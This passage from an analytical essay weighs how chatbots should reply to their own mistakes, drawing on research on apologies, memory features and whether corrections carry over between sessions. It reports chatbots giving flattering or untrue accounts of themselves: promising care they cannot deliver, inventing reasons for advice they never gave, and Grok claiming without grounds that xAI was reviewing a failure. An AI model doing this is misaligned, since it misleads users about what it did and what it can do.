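"You're right" confirms her objection, which is useful if the chatbot would have disagreed with a mistaken objection, but the radish example suggests that it might not have. "I'm so sorry" may comfort her but gives her no information about the dates. "That was my mistake" adds little to "My answer was wrong". "I should have checked" implies that the chatbot skipped an available check, which misleads her if the product has no calendar or code tool. "I'll be more careful next time" gives her a reason to check less, and a bad one if the chatbot has no memory feature.

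The stated cause, "March has 31 days and I counted 30", is the addition that could help her most. Suppose she is the tenant working out when to give notice and has asked about several dates. If the chatbot counted 30 days in March, she should recheck every answer that runs past the end of March and can leave the others alone. But the explanation is only useful if it is true, and ChatGPT explained just as specifically why it had given advice about radishes when it had given none. Here she can at least confirm that counting 30 days in March gives 44.

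An apology may also make the tenant less likely to look for the cause of the error. *Artificial Normality* (Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on how humanlike a chatbot seems. When the chatbot seemed more human, people treated an error as more normal, made less effort to work out what had caused it, and were less dissatisfied with the service. The experiments concerned humanlike design in general, so they don't show that an apology has the same effect, though apologising is one of the more human things a chatbot can do. Brendel and colleagues present the result as a reason to make error-prone chatbots more humanlike. It is a reason for a company that measures satisfaction, but the tenant needs to know which of her other dates are wrong.

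Frequent apologies may also be worth less. Szanton (2025) describes research by Okimoto and colleagues in which people who had been thinking about how many high-profile apologies there had been recently were more likely to expect an apology and less likely to find it satisfying. If the same is true of chatbots, one that says "I'm so sorry" over a one-day error will have little to add when it has done real damage. Szanton also mentions a study in which children of six and seven accepted a robot's apology more readily than a person's, possibly because they thought people apologised only to conform. Robots might lose that advantage if they apologised all the time.

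### When a correction seems curt

Plain correction could still annoy people. In the drink experiment by Lee and colleagues, the robot seemed more polite when it apologised than when it only said "OK", but an offer to try again helped too. A plain correction admits the error and fixes it, so it is closer to that offer than to "OK". People may also be less angry than designers suppose. In *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, Qin, Zhou and Zhong tested 250 people and found that errors by human agents provoked stronger negative emotions than errors by AI agents, whether the error was minor or severe. They did not compare an apology with a plain correction, so their result doesn't show which works better.

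The case against the word "sorry" is weak. The word takes almost no time to read, and few people would stop checking dates because of it. In experiments by Kraus and Pompe that Harland and colleagues review, people trusted an error message more when "Sorry" came before it. Even Magnus and colleagues grant that rote apologies may have some value as rituals of politeness. Their warning applies much more strongly to elaborate apologies, which users are more likely to mistake for real contrition.

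They also concede that there may be "usability reasons" for chatbots to produce output that looks like an apology. A better system might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors, match its expressed remorse to the gravity of the harm, and discourage people from relying on it where it is unreliable. They think it would still not feel remorse and that some users would still misunderstand it. But they accept that elaborate apologies could be justified on balance, depending on how the technology develops and how savvy users are, provided users know they are dealing with a chatbot.

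At the other extreme, they raise the possibility that chatbots should not use first-person pronouns at all. Under that rule, even the plain correction would change from "My answer was wrong" to "The answer above was wrong", and the user would lose nothing.

### Errors that the right answer does not repair

The example of the dates favours plain correction because the correct number repairs almost all of the damage. If the tenant has already missed her deadline, "My answer was wrong. There are 45 days" is accurate, but it ignores what has happened to her, and most people would find it cold. A chatbot can acknowledge her loss without expressing regret: "My answer was wrong, and you missed your deadline because of it. The correct count was 45 days." The acknowledgement adds a fact, so the argument about make-believe doesn't apply to it. The chatbot could then tell her what to do about the missed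 deadline, which she probably needs more than sympathy.

The user who told Copilot about the $130 raises a different problem. If the chatbot has no record of the earlier answer, it can't correct it and has only the user's word that it was wrong. It could honestly reply that it can't see the earlier conversation but can check the answer if the user pastes it in. This reply acknowledges the loss less than Copilot's did, but it doesn't accept blame for something the chatbot can't examine.

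Plain correction is least adequate when the error itself insults the user. If a woman says that she likes problem-solving and a chatbot steers her towards nursing or teaching, it can list engineering careers in its next reply and still leave her with a complaint, because it has not acknowledged the insult. Participants in the study by Ashktorab and colleagues preferred an empathic apology in this scenario, but not in those about facts or citations. Yet Magnus and colleagues think that a rote apology is insufficient after significant harm and "may even be insulting". If they are right that chatbots can offer nothing more than a rote apology, neither a correction nor an apology from the chatbot will be enough.

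Sometimes people can apologise instead of the chatbot. In January 2026 several news outlets reported that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologised for generating a sexualised image of two young girls. By then, governments around the world were objecting to such images, according to Chan's *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (2026). Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) points out that a user had asked Grok to write "a heartfelt apology note". In the note, Grok expressed deep regret and said that xAI was reviewing the matter. Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok produced one that dismissed the image as "just pixels". Neither response was evidence of what the company thought. According to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026), X, the platform on which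 Grok operates, officially responded by blaming the users who had prompted Grok and did not apologise for how it worked.

The article *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* argues that headlines about Grok's remorse let the people who made the decisions avoid responsibility. A plain correction would have been no better than an apology from Grok, since there was no right answer to supply. But the girls in the picture and their families could reasonably have wanted an apology from xAI, which could have accepted responsibility and changed the product.

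## The case for promising only what the system can do

The girls' families might have wanted an apology from xAI that included a product change, which Grok had no power to make. A promise of improvement requires someone or something that can carry it out, but the other parts of an apology have different requirements. A third view of how chatbots should respond to their errors is that designers should work out what each part of a human apology requires and keep the parts that a particular chatbot can perform. The result may be warmer than a plain correction, but it never commits the chatbot to anything it can't do.

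### What each part requires

A correction requires the right answer, but a chatbot that has just got a date calculation wrong may get it wrong again. One that accepts every objection will also sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. So when a user objects to the answer 44, the chatbot should count again before it agrees with her.

Accepting blame requires a causal link between the chatbot and the error. In the date calculation, the link is visible because the chatbot's answer of 44 appears earlier in the conversation. If the user had typed the wrong start date, the chatbot would have no miscount to admit. ChatGPT had no link to the radish advice, and Copilot couldn't check whether it had anything to do with the lost $130. A causal link doesn't require a mind. A faulty departure board can make a passenger miss a train, though nobody would call the board guilty. By saying "My answer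 was wrong", a chatbot accepts only this causal responsibility, whereas "I should have checked" suggests that it neglected a duty.

Remorse requires feeling, and a designer can't settle whether chatbots have feelings by choosing their words. A cautious designer will therefore prefer sentences that are true either way, such as an acknowledgement of the user's loss. The reply can still include "sorry", since people also use the word to express plain sympathy, but it shouldn't depend on it.

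A promise to improve requires something that connects today's exchange to the later occasion, such as the conversation itself, a saved note or a change by the developer. The chatbot must also be able to do what it promises. If it can run code, promising to use code for date calculations may help it keep that promise, because the promise will be in the model's input when the next calculation comes up.

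Often the chatbot can do the work immediately instead of making a promise. Suppose the tenant has already asked about two other dates. The chatbot could write, "I've recalculated your other two dates in code. The first was right, and the second should be 12 May." This helps her more than any promise about later answers, and it requires no memory beyond the conversation.

### A temporary worker on her last day

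On a temp typist's last afternoon at an office, the manager notices that she has put the wrong date in a letter to a client. She can admit the mistake, apologize if she is sorry, and retype the letter. She can also offer to check the day's other letters before she leaves, or write a note for her replacement. But she shouldn't say "I'll do better tomorrow", because she won't be there.

The typist clearly has feelings and intentions, and unlike the man with amnesia she will probably remember the letter for weeks. But she won't be working in that job tomorrow, and that alone rules out the promise to do better, as it does for a chatbot without memory. A manager who knows she is leaving will discount the promise, as the tourist did the waiter's, but one whom the agency never told may rely on it and leave the next day's letters on her desk.

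Unlike a replacement typist, who may not be prone to the same slip, a new session runs on the same weights as the old one, so the same error could easily recur. This makes the note more important. A chatbot that can't save a note can give it to the user instead: "If you start a new chat, ask for date sums to be done in code."

### Norms for the job of assistant

The manager might have enjoyed hearing the typist's promise, but that doesn't settle whether the typist should have made it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that developers training AI systems should separate what people prefer from how a system should behave. It opposes the "preferentist" approach, which treats an AI system as aligned (roughly, behaving as it should) when it satisfies people's preferences.

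Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences can't play that role because people construct them from values and reasons, and the results vary with context, change over time and depend on other people. Raters usually judge how good a reply is of its kind, for instance how well it follows instructions. A reward model trained on those judgements can be a reasonable guide in the same context but is unlikely to be one elsewhere. They therefore accept reward training for narrow tasks in which people can readily trade one value against another, such as maths homework, where correctness competes with brevity. For an assistant that helps someone in many contexts over a long period, they propose training towards the normative ideal of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake in the system should help define.

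A date calculation is close to the homework example. A rater can judge the answer, but not whether the chatbot will keep a promise about next time. On the role-based view, the developer should ask whether a good assistant would make that promise if it would start tomorrow with no record of today. It presumably wouldn't, even if raters liked the promise.

The best objection is that the assistant's role may call for the promise. People's idea of a good assistant comes from human assistants, who apologise and promise to take more care, and whose employers would think less of them if they didn't. If everyone with a stake in chatbots met to settle the norms, they might well choose the contrite reply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves support part of this objection when they point out that raters already apply norms, because a rater who judges whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful isn't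 reporting what she would personally like to receive. If raters applying these criteria favour the contrite reply, their choices are some evidence of what the norm is.

This objection refutes the claim that the role rules out regret, but it gives less support to the promise. Human assistants can promise to do better because they will return the next day, and the typist example shows that the norm no longer applies when they won't. Whether a chatbot can keep a promise depends on the product, and a rater reading a single conversation usually can't tell whether it can.

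Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also complain that current methods conflate judgements about one norm with preferences all things considered. A developer could separate the two by asking raters which reply they prefer and engineers whether the product can do what each reply promises. That would catch the false promises, but it wouldn't show how much a chatbot with a memory feature ought to promise, and the role-based view doesn't settle that either.

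### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, though the company says its released models don't yet fully do so. Under the October 2025 version, a model that makes a significant error should try to acknowledge it immediately, then correct course or ask the user how to proceed. The model isn't required to apologize or to learn from the error. The company itself plans to revise the document using feedback and lessons from serving users.

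Two of the examples show how little an apology affects the grade. In one, the model names Sydney as the capital of Australia and immediately corrects this to Canberra without apologising. In the other, it gets a pair of equations wrong, solves them again and adds "I apologize for the error above." OpenAI grades both replies "minor issues", which ranks them below a reply that is right the first time and above one that leaves the error uncorrected.

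Other OpenAI rules affect how a model can apologize. Models shouldn't pretend to have feelings, or confidently claim that they have or lack subjective experience. They may respond naturally to pleasantries, and one approved reply begins "I'm sorry you're feeling lonely tonight". But they may not tell white lies. It is hard to say whether "I'll be more careful next time" is a pleasantry or a white lie. A defender of the ritual reading would call it a pleasantry. For a user who might rely on it, it is closer to a white lie, and it also conflicts with the rule that models should be forthright about their capabilities.

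The rule about impossible instructions is easier to apply. OpenAI wants a model to say explicitly when it can't follow an instruction, and then to follow the ones it can. A chatbot without memory can't follow "never make that mistake again" beyond the current session, so under this rule it would say so and commit to avoiding the mistake only within that session.

When a frustrated user complains about hearing both sides of every question, the approved sample reply promises to take the user's perspective "from here on out in this conversation". It continues, "If you want me to behave this way in future conversations, just ask." The first sentence is a good limited commitment that specifies what the chatbot will do and for how long. The second is less clear, because the user can't tell whether to ask once or at the start of every conversation.

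Most of these rules are defaults, so a shop that builds a chatbot on one of the company's models could instruct it to apologise at length.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update of 18 August 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The update also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to complaints about errors the chatbot can't see. The claim that ChatGPT had given bad advice about radishes was false, and the Copilot user's claim was unsupported. The update also removed guidance that OpenAI considered outdated because it was written for models older than its reasoning models. The removed guidance may include the examples in which a model corrects itself halfway through an answer.

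### Promising on the company's behalf

Only the developer can prevent some errors, so a chatbot's reply may refer to what the developer will do. Grok did this in its post about the two girls, which the Los Angeles Times quotes in *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children*. Grok dated the image to 28 December 2025, estimated the girls' ages at 12 to 16, called the incident "a failure in safeguards", and ended with "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues." In a reply to another user, Grok wrote that improvements were under way to block such requests entirely.

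In one respect this is better than "I'll be more careful", because it refers to a company that can change the product. But on Searle's account speakers can promise only their own acts, so Grok couldn't make this promise for xAI. At most the sentence reports that a review is under way, and its reliability depends on where Grok got the information. Grok might have drawn on a public statement or on instructions from the company. It might equally have produced the sentence because corporate apologies tend to end that way, and a user had asked it for a heartfelt apology. Readers can't tell from the post which happened. xAI did not immediately respond when the Los Angeles Times asked for comment. Until the company confirms the review, the sentence is very weak evidence that one exists, though it does give a journalist something specific to ask about.

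The sentence could also do harm. Readers who believe that a company is already reviewing a failure have less reason to demand a review, and if there is no review, the chatbot has shielded the company from pressure it deserved. xAI can make its own statements. According to the Los Angeles Times, it apologised in 2025 after Grok posted antisemitic remarks praising Hitler. Magnus and colleagues think designers benefit when users are clear about who or what is responsible for a chatbot's failures, partly because of regulation and partly because this clarity helps people to trust these tools only where they should.

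A chatbot making a limited commitment can still mention the developer if it has grounds for what it says. It could link to a statement the company has published. If there isn't one, it could explain how to report the reply and admit that it doesn't know whether anyone will act on the report.

### Does it sound evasive?

People may find limited commitments evasive or legalistic. Suppose a user complains about an incorrect date and the chatbot replies, "I do not retain information between conversations and therefore cannot undertake to avoid similar errors." The reply may be accurate, but it sounds like a legal disclaimer and describes the software instead of addressing the mistake.

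Much of this is a matter of wording. "I'll use code for the other dates in this chat" is just as limited, but it tells the user what she will get and leaves the limit implicit. OpenAI's rule of thumb for mentioning uncertainty would also work for deciding when to state the limit outright, which is when doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. Someone who wanted a single date needs no warning about memory, but the tenant who writes "Great, I'll ask you about the other flat tomorrow" does, because she is about to rely on a correction that the next session won't contain. Saying nothing at that point would come close to what OpenAI calls lying by omission.

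There is a little evidence that admitting a limit needn't put people off. In the drink experiment by Lee and colleagues, people trusted the robot more when it had warned them it might confuse one soda with another. But that warning came before the error, and the same words afterwards might have sounded like an excuse. The objection is probably strongest after serious harm, when a remark about what the chatbot will check in future will grate however it is phrased.

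### When the model does not know what it will keep

To promise only what it can do, a chatbot needs accurate information about its own abilities. The model may have no more information than its users about whether a memory feature is on, and a rule about honest promises doesn't supply it. A speaker on the OpenAI Podcast explained that the *Model Spec* isn't a complete description of ChatGPT, and gave memory as an example of a product feature it doesn't cover.

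If every chatbot said "I won't remember this," the statement would be false for those with a memory feature turned on. That mistake could be worse than an empty promise. A user who believes the disclaimer might mention an illness, and the chatbot might bring it up weeks later while a colleague is looking at her screen.

A promise about the current session is safer because it doesn't depend on the memory setting, but it can still fail in a very long conversation. OpenAI explains that when a ChatGPT conversation outgrows what the model can process, the software cuts part of it, and the user may not realise. The software favours the newest and most relevant text, so a recent promise will probably survive, but a promise about the next few dates is more likely to be kept than one about everything "from now on". For later sessions, the chatbot can make its statement conditional: "If memory is on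 in your settings, I may be able to use this correction another time. Otherwise you'd need to remind me."

Developers could remove most of the uncertainty. In OpenAI's description, a message to the model lists the tools it can use, so the model can check that it is able to run code before promising to. A developer could add a line to that message stating whether memory is on, and have the software confirm each note it saves. The chatbot could then write "I've saved a note to use code for date sums", which reports something that has already happened. The user would still need to know whether the model will receive the note when she next asks about a date, and whether the note will change the answer.

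## What a chatbot can carry into the next conversation

When a chatbot says "I'll be more careful next time," "next time" could mean ten minutes later in the same conversation, the next day in a new one, when another user asks a similar question, or when the developer releases a new model. Keeping the promise would require a different mechanism in each case, and the user has little control over most of them.

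### Four kinds of next time

Later in the same session, the correction is normally still in the context window, so the model only has to apply it. The user has most of the control because she can repeat the correction whenever she likes. The promise fails if the software cuts the correction from a very long conversation, or if the model has the correction but still gives an answer shaped by the original mistake.

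For a correction about dates to carry into the same user's next session, the memory feature has to save something about it and place that in the context window when a date question comes up, and the model has to act on it. The company designs the feature and the user can switch it off, but the software usually selects what to save and retrieve. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), a paper on errors in assistants' memories, describes failures at each step. In one case, a user ignored a suggestion and asked about a passport instead, and the memory system saved the suggestion as the user's preference. In another, the system kept the whole conversation but didn't retrieve the relevant part when the user later asked about returning four scarves. In a third, the user accepted a suggestion with an explicit restriction, and a DeepSeek model mentioned the restriction but still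 applied the suggestion to a person the restriction excluded.

For other users to benefit, the developer has to change either the weights or the standing instructions the model receives at the start of each conversation. The weights change slowly. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Training is not the same as chatting* (2024), quotes an Anthropic engineer who says that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same model file, which never changes once loaded. The tenant's correction can reach other users through the weights only if the developer retrains the model and her chat, or something like it, influences the training. She controls only whether the developer has permission to use her chat. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the company may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on.

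A company can change a chatbot's instructions overnight. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT too agreeable. According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, the company changed the instructions late on a Sunday night and then restored the previous version of the model. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept agreeableness in check. Users' feedback had affected the model's weights, but it had probably helped make the chatbot worse.

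A successor model has new weights, so an earlier fix survives only if the developer's training or instructions reproduce it. A developer could keep the failed date sum as a test and run it on every new version. The user's saved notes are outside the weights, so they can outlast a model and even move to another company. Anthropic's import feature uses a prompt, which Willison reproduces, to get a rival chatbot to list, among other things, "Preferences and corrections I've made to your behavior". But notes can disappear when a company rebuilds its memory feature. After Anthropic moved users to a new version in 2026, it let them export their old notes until 9 September in case Claude seemed to have forgotten something.

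### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep

ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of notes, and the model usually added one only after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July." OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) explains that since April 2025 a background process has drawn on past chats without such requests. A more capable version began rolling out to paying users in the United States in June 2026. The Austrian news site Kosmo reports in *Neue Memory-Funktion* that OpenAI then extended it to more countries and plans.

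Google added memory of past chats to Gemini in August 2025. 9to5Google (2025) reported that the feature was available to free and paid users, at first in selected countries. Google has since announced it for the UK. The table summarises the companies' own descriptions, mainly from OpenAI's help page, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

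| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software saves | A summary that it updates in the background, and details the user asks it to remember | Notes sorted by topic, written during the chat, and anything the user asks it to remember | Information that the user enters or asks it to remember |
| What it can retrieve | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, and on some plans files and connected apps | Saved topics, and past chats on paid plans | Saved information and past chats |
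| Which accounts have it | Varies by plan, region and workspace | On by default for Free, Pro and Max; off for Team and Enterprise until an owner turns it on | Past-chat memory is on by default; saved information requires signing in and excludes under-18s |
| How to switch it off | Settings, Personalization, Memory | Settings, Memory, then pause or reset | Settings, Personal context |
| Sessions that add nothing to memory | Temporary chats | Incognito chats | Temporary chats |

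A chatbot with memory turned on may still not save a particular correction. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail or search the user's history for every response. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises users to use saved memories for anything ChatGPT must remember. So the tenant would do better to say "remember to run my date sums in code" than to count on the chatbot to remember her complaint.

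ChatGPT's memory may at one time have kept her complaint but not the promise. In September 2025 Willison relayed Shlok Khemani's finding that ChatGPT's record of recent conversations contained the user's messages but not the assistant's replies. Under that design, the next session could include "March has 31 days, not 30" but not "I'll be more careful". OpenAI has since rebuilt the system, so this may no longer be true.

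### How far the premise still holds

Chatbots now usually keep some information between sessions when their memory features are on. Anthropic now includes free accounts in its memory feature, so Magnus and colleagues' 2025 remark that free versions couldn't draw on earlier conversations is out of date.

The premise that chatbots lack persistent memory still holds completely when the user has turned memory off or opened an incognito chat in Claude or a temporary chat in Gemini. It holds for Claude in a workplace whose owner hasn't enabled memory, and for products that a business builds on a model without adding memory software. Willison's description of the model itself as a "stateless" function also remains accurate. With memory on, the premise holds only in a weaker form, because something may carry over, but neither the user nor the model can be sure that the correction will.

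### A saved note and a changed disposition

A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way. The companies' examples of what to save are mostly facts and instructions. Google suggests "Always give me vegetarian recipes", and Anthropic mentions a deadline that has moved. "Run date sums in code" is also an instruction, and a model that reads it in a later session can follow it.

With only "be more careful" in its context window, a model would have to guess what to be careful about and what to do differently. Its only change might be an added sentence assuring the user that it had checked.

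When people change, they often change more than they said they would. A clerk embarrassed by a mistake about March may start checking leap years and time zones too, though nobody mentioned them. A note carried into a chatbot's next conversation covers only what it names and whatever the model infers from it. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) argues from the design of current assistants, not from an experiment, that corrections "do not become standing dispositions across sessions" because the weights stay fixed and nothing else enforces what the model has learned.

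That seems right about the model but may be too strong about the product. If a note about code reached every session and the model always followed it, the tenant could hardly tell the note from a disposition as long as she asked about dates. She would notice the difference when she asked how many hours separated two flights.

Some research systems show how much software it takes to make even a specific correction last. *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) describes a tool that summarises academic papers and stores each correction a user makes to its text. Whenever the tool regenerates the text, it adds every stored correction to the prompt, with an instruction to use the corrected wording and exclude the original. This is about as close as current software comes to keeping a promise, and the correction is easy to store because it is already text.

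In ordinary conversation, the software first has to recognise a correction. *MindMemOS* (2026) notes that users correct the assistant but rarely ask it to change its memory. The system therefore searches recent sessions in the background for signs of correction. It tries to separate corrections that apply only to the current task, such as "No, count from the 3rd", from those that should last, as "Always count in code" probably should.

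A specific lesson can also be wrong. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), an AI agent had saved a rule for reading lists that arrive a page at a time, which was to keep going until a page has fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it took a first page of 5 items for the last page and missed the rest. It had previously passed the same task without the rule. The researchers rewrote the rule by hand so that it no longer depended on guessing the limit, and the score on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7 to 73.0. The agent had drawn the faulty rule from many earlier episodes, so how often a lesson recurs does not show whether it is true.

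The software could also save the wrong lesson from an error in a date calculation. If the chatbot counted 30 days in March instead of 31, the software might save the lesson "add one day to date calculations". That would correct the chatbot's answer from 44 to 45, but it would make the answer one day too high for any calculation that begins and ends in April.

### When the correction is still in view

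A promise ought to be easiest to keep within the same session. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on a correction that they can still read. In the paper's example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a product launch failed. The assistant adds the causes but keeps the softened description of the failure that it wrote for a board.

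The main experiments used 290 generated tasks in writing, planning and coding, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one version of each task, the ambiguous request came before the clarification, and in another the order was reversed. The information was equivalent, but the order affected how often the final answer succeeded.

| Model | All information at once | Clarification first | Ambiguous request first |
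|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 50.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 55.4% | 45.7% |

Lin and colleagues also measured "contamination", or traces of the abandoned interpretation in the final answer. On their scale it averaged 0.125 in writing and 0.256 in coding, where an early assumption can end up in the structure of a program. A model could acknowledge the correction and still produce a contaminated answer. Explicitly telling the model to discard its earlier interpretation reduced contamination.

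The models in this experiment are well behind current models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the judging. The tasks involved misunderstood requests, which may be harder to correct than a miscount. The closest equivalent in date arithmetic would be a chatbot that corrects 44 to 45 in a tenancy calculation but leaves the old moving date in the letter it drafts from the result.

Precise corrections work much better. *OptionWorld* (2026) tested language models as long-term assistants over several simulated days of work. When the models submitted something incomplete, they received a message that specified the missing field, the format for the revision and the need to take the value from a source they had inspected. The repair succeeded in 91 of 99 cases in one group and 109 of 126 in another. These messages left the models very little to work out, and the paper distinguishes following them from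 deciding independently when to return to unfinished work. The results support promising a specific act within a session, but not promising to be "more careful", which leaves the model to work out later what to do.

### When the same mistake comes round again

The most direct evidence about later sessions comes from programmers' complaints. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) analysed 32 very long records of people working with coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a user's correction. From these they made 19 new tasks, with 29 checks on whether the agent did what the user had wanted, such as cleaning up temporary files. The prompts left out the preference, so an agent had to get it from whatever memory it had. They tested six models under five conditions.

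| What the agent had from earlier corrections | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit criteria, and software to check them | 70.1% |

Retrieval was one obstacle, since agents using Mem0 did worse than agents given every rule. But even the agents given every rule violated nearly half of the preferences. Some acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in their plan, then finished the task without following it, much like a chatbot that promises to be careful and then miscounts again.

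The checks made a larger difference than better retrieval. The system that Zhou and colleagues propose, also called TellOnce, uses software to turn a correction into a rule with a stated scope and, where possible, a test of whether the agent has complied. Each rule is based on the user's own words, so a chatbot's promise to improve would not count as one. The software keeps a clear rule as guidance if it can't test it reliably, and leaves an ambiguous rule inactive. For example, "Run date sums in code" would probably get a test, because a log shows whether code ran, but "Be more careful" would be guidance at best.

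Zhou and colleagues then let simulated users correct agents on a set of learning tasks, froze what the agents had stored, and tested them on new tasks without further corrections. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol violated the users' preferences in 100% of the applicable checks with no memory, 93.0% with Mem0 and 39.2% with TellOnce. On a set of travel-planning tasks, the figures were 56.2%, 47.5% and 12.6%. Scores for completing the tasks hardly changed. The researchers were testing their own system, TellOnce, and a rival, PGMem, came close to it on the travel tasks, with 15.6%. Still, the results indicate that an unchanged model can learn from a correction if other software does much of the remembering and checking.

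Preferences are not quite errors, since an agent that leaves temporary files behind hasn't got anything wrong. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) comes closer to the tenant's question. It tested an agent three times on each of 185 tasks that the agent had previously failed. The agent succeeded all three times on 9.7% of the tasks without saved lessons, and on 18.9% with lessons saved from repairing the earlier mistake. Even with the lessons, it failed at least once on about four tasks in five. These tasks were hard, and a mistake in a date calculation should be easier to fix.

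Learning can also take many sessions, so an agent that does improve may still not do better "next time." In *FINCOSMOS* (2026), an agent practised ten finance tasks with feedback while editing its own memory. Each session had to pass 15 checks. For the median task, the agent needed 34.5 sessions to reach acceptance, failing 6.3 checks per session over the first five sessions and 2.6 over the last five before acceptance.

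An old error can persist alongside its correction. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a user who had earlier shown interest in the Pacific Islands asked for material on Indian classical music. The agent recognised the newer interest but still worked the older one into its answer. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines agents that save a user's mistaken claims and rely on them later. Taking the claim back in conversation helped less than telling the agent to edit its notes. Two such instructions reduced later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% in one agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another, but about three quarters of the saved claims stayed in the notes.

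None of these experiments tested the memory features that most people use. OpenAI reports that its 2026 system is better than earlier ones at recalling facts, following preferences and keeping up with the passage of time. Those preferences would include "use code for dates", if the user had asked for it. But the reported improvements don't show whether ChatGPT repeats a miscount after a user has only objected to it.

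### What users think a chatbot remembers

How much the promise misleads someone depends on what she already believes about memory. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, using ChatGPT's memory feature as the main example. They found four ways that participants thought about memory.

Some participants thought that memory lasted only for one conversation, and they might start a new chat to get away from an instruction that had gone wrong. Others thought that their chats became part of the model's training data. A third group thought that the software summarised conversations and picked out points to keep, which is fairly close to how ChatGPT now works. The rest said they didn't know. One of the participants who had not used the memory feature was an AI researcher.

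Someone who believes that a chatbot's memory ends with the conversation will discount a promise to do better "next time", and may be wrong to if the memory feature is on. Someone who believes that every chat trains the model has the most reason to trust the promise and is the most likely to be disappointed. Willison suspected in 2024 that this second belief was one of the most common misconceptions about language models. He had heard of people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT, hoping to train a better chatbot.

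Eighteen interviews can't show how common each belief is, and the participants were mostly students or graduates in their twenties. Danisan (2026), in *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions*, interviewed 12 frequent users of ChatGPT and Character.AI about being forgotten. When the forgotten information mattered to them, they often experienced the lapse as a break in the relationship, and they worked to restore continuity themselves. But the recruiting message asked for people whose chatbot had forgotten important conversations, so this sample also can't show how often users expect to be remembered.

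On OpenAI's forum, a user called sai complained in *Clarification needed on memory and tracking promises in ChatGPT* that the assistant often said it could "track" or "remember" an issue and then lost all context in a new chat. The complaint shows that at least one user took such statements as information about the product rather than as a courtesy.

Users may also fail to notice when memory affects a reply. Josh Joseph, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Your Chatbot has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, imagines someone who mentions money worries and weeks later gets career advice that leans towards higher-paying jobs, with no sign of why. ChatGPT can now list sources below a reply, including saved memories and past chats, but OpenAI says the list may not show everything that shaped the reply. Google admits that Gemini's label for saved information is sometimes wrong. So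 a user can't reliably tell from one reply whether a correction carried over.

### Repeating the error in a fresh session

The tenant can find out by testing the chatbot again in a new session. After correcting the answer of 44 and receiving the promise, she closes the first session. In the new one she asks, without mentioning the earlier error, how many days there are between 12 March and 9 April. The answer is 28, and a chatbot that counts 30 days in March will give 27.

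One right answer proves little, because the chatbot might have got it right anyway. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, agents with no memory of the corrections still followed almost a third of them. If a chatbot gets such sums wrong one time in five, it will get any one of them right 80% of the time without having learned anything. The chance of getting them all right by luck falls below 5% only after 14 independent sums. A better test is to ask the same questions in sessions with and without access to the saved correction.

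ChatGPT's temporary chats are convenient for this test. OpenAI lets the user choose at the start whether a temporary chat can read existing memories. The chat doesn't add to them either way, so earlier trials can't influence later ones. The tester should leave custom instructions empty and plugins off, because the choice about memory also controls those. The tester should also allow some time after the correction for the memory to update.

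What the tester measures depends on what the chatbot promised. If it said it would run date sums in code, the tester checks whether it ran code, and a right answer worked out some other way doesn't count. "I'll be more careful" names no specific action, so the tester can only compare error rates. Adding a sum that crosses the end of May, such as 20 May to 8 June, would show whether the chatbot had stored only a fact about March or had changed how it handles dates. If the promise covers other users, the tester needs a second account that never saw the correction, and compares its results with those from before the developer's change. If it covers future models, the tester has to ask the same questions again after each release.

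## Whether raters reward the promise or other parts of the reply

The tenant can test a promise by opening a new session and asking for another date calculation, but raters only compare replies within one conversation. If raters like "I'll be more careful next time" for its own sake, training will favour it whether or not the chatbot can keep it. If they like only the admission, explanation or tone that usually comes with it, developers could drop the promise without making the reply less appealing to raters. The available experiments tend to support the second possibility, but none varies the promise alone.

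### Three apologies for the same mistake

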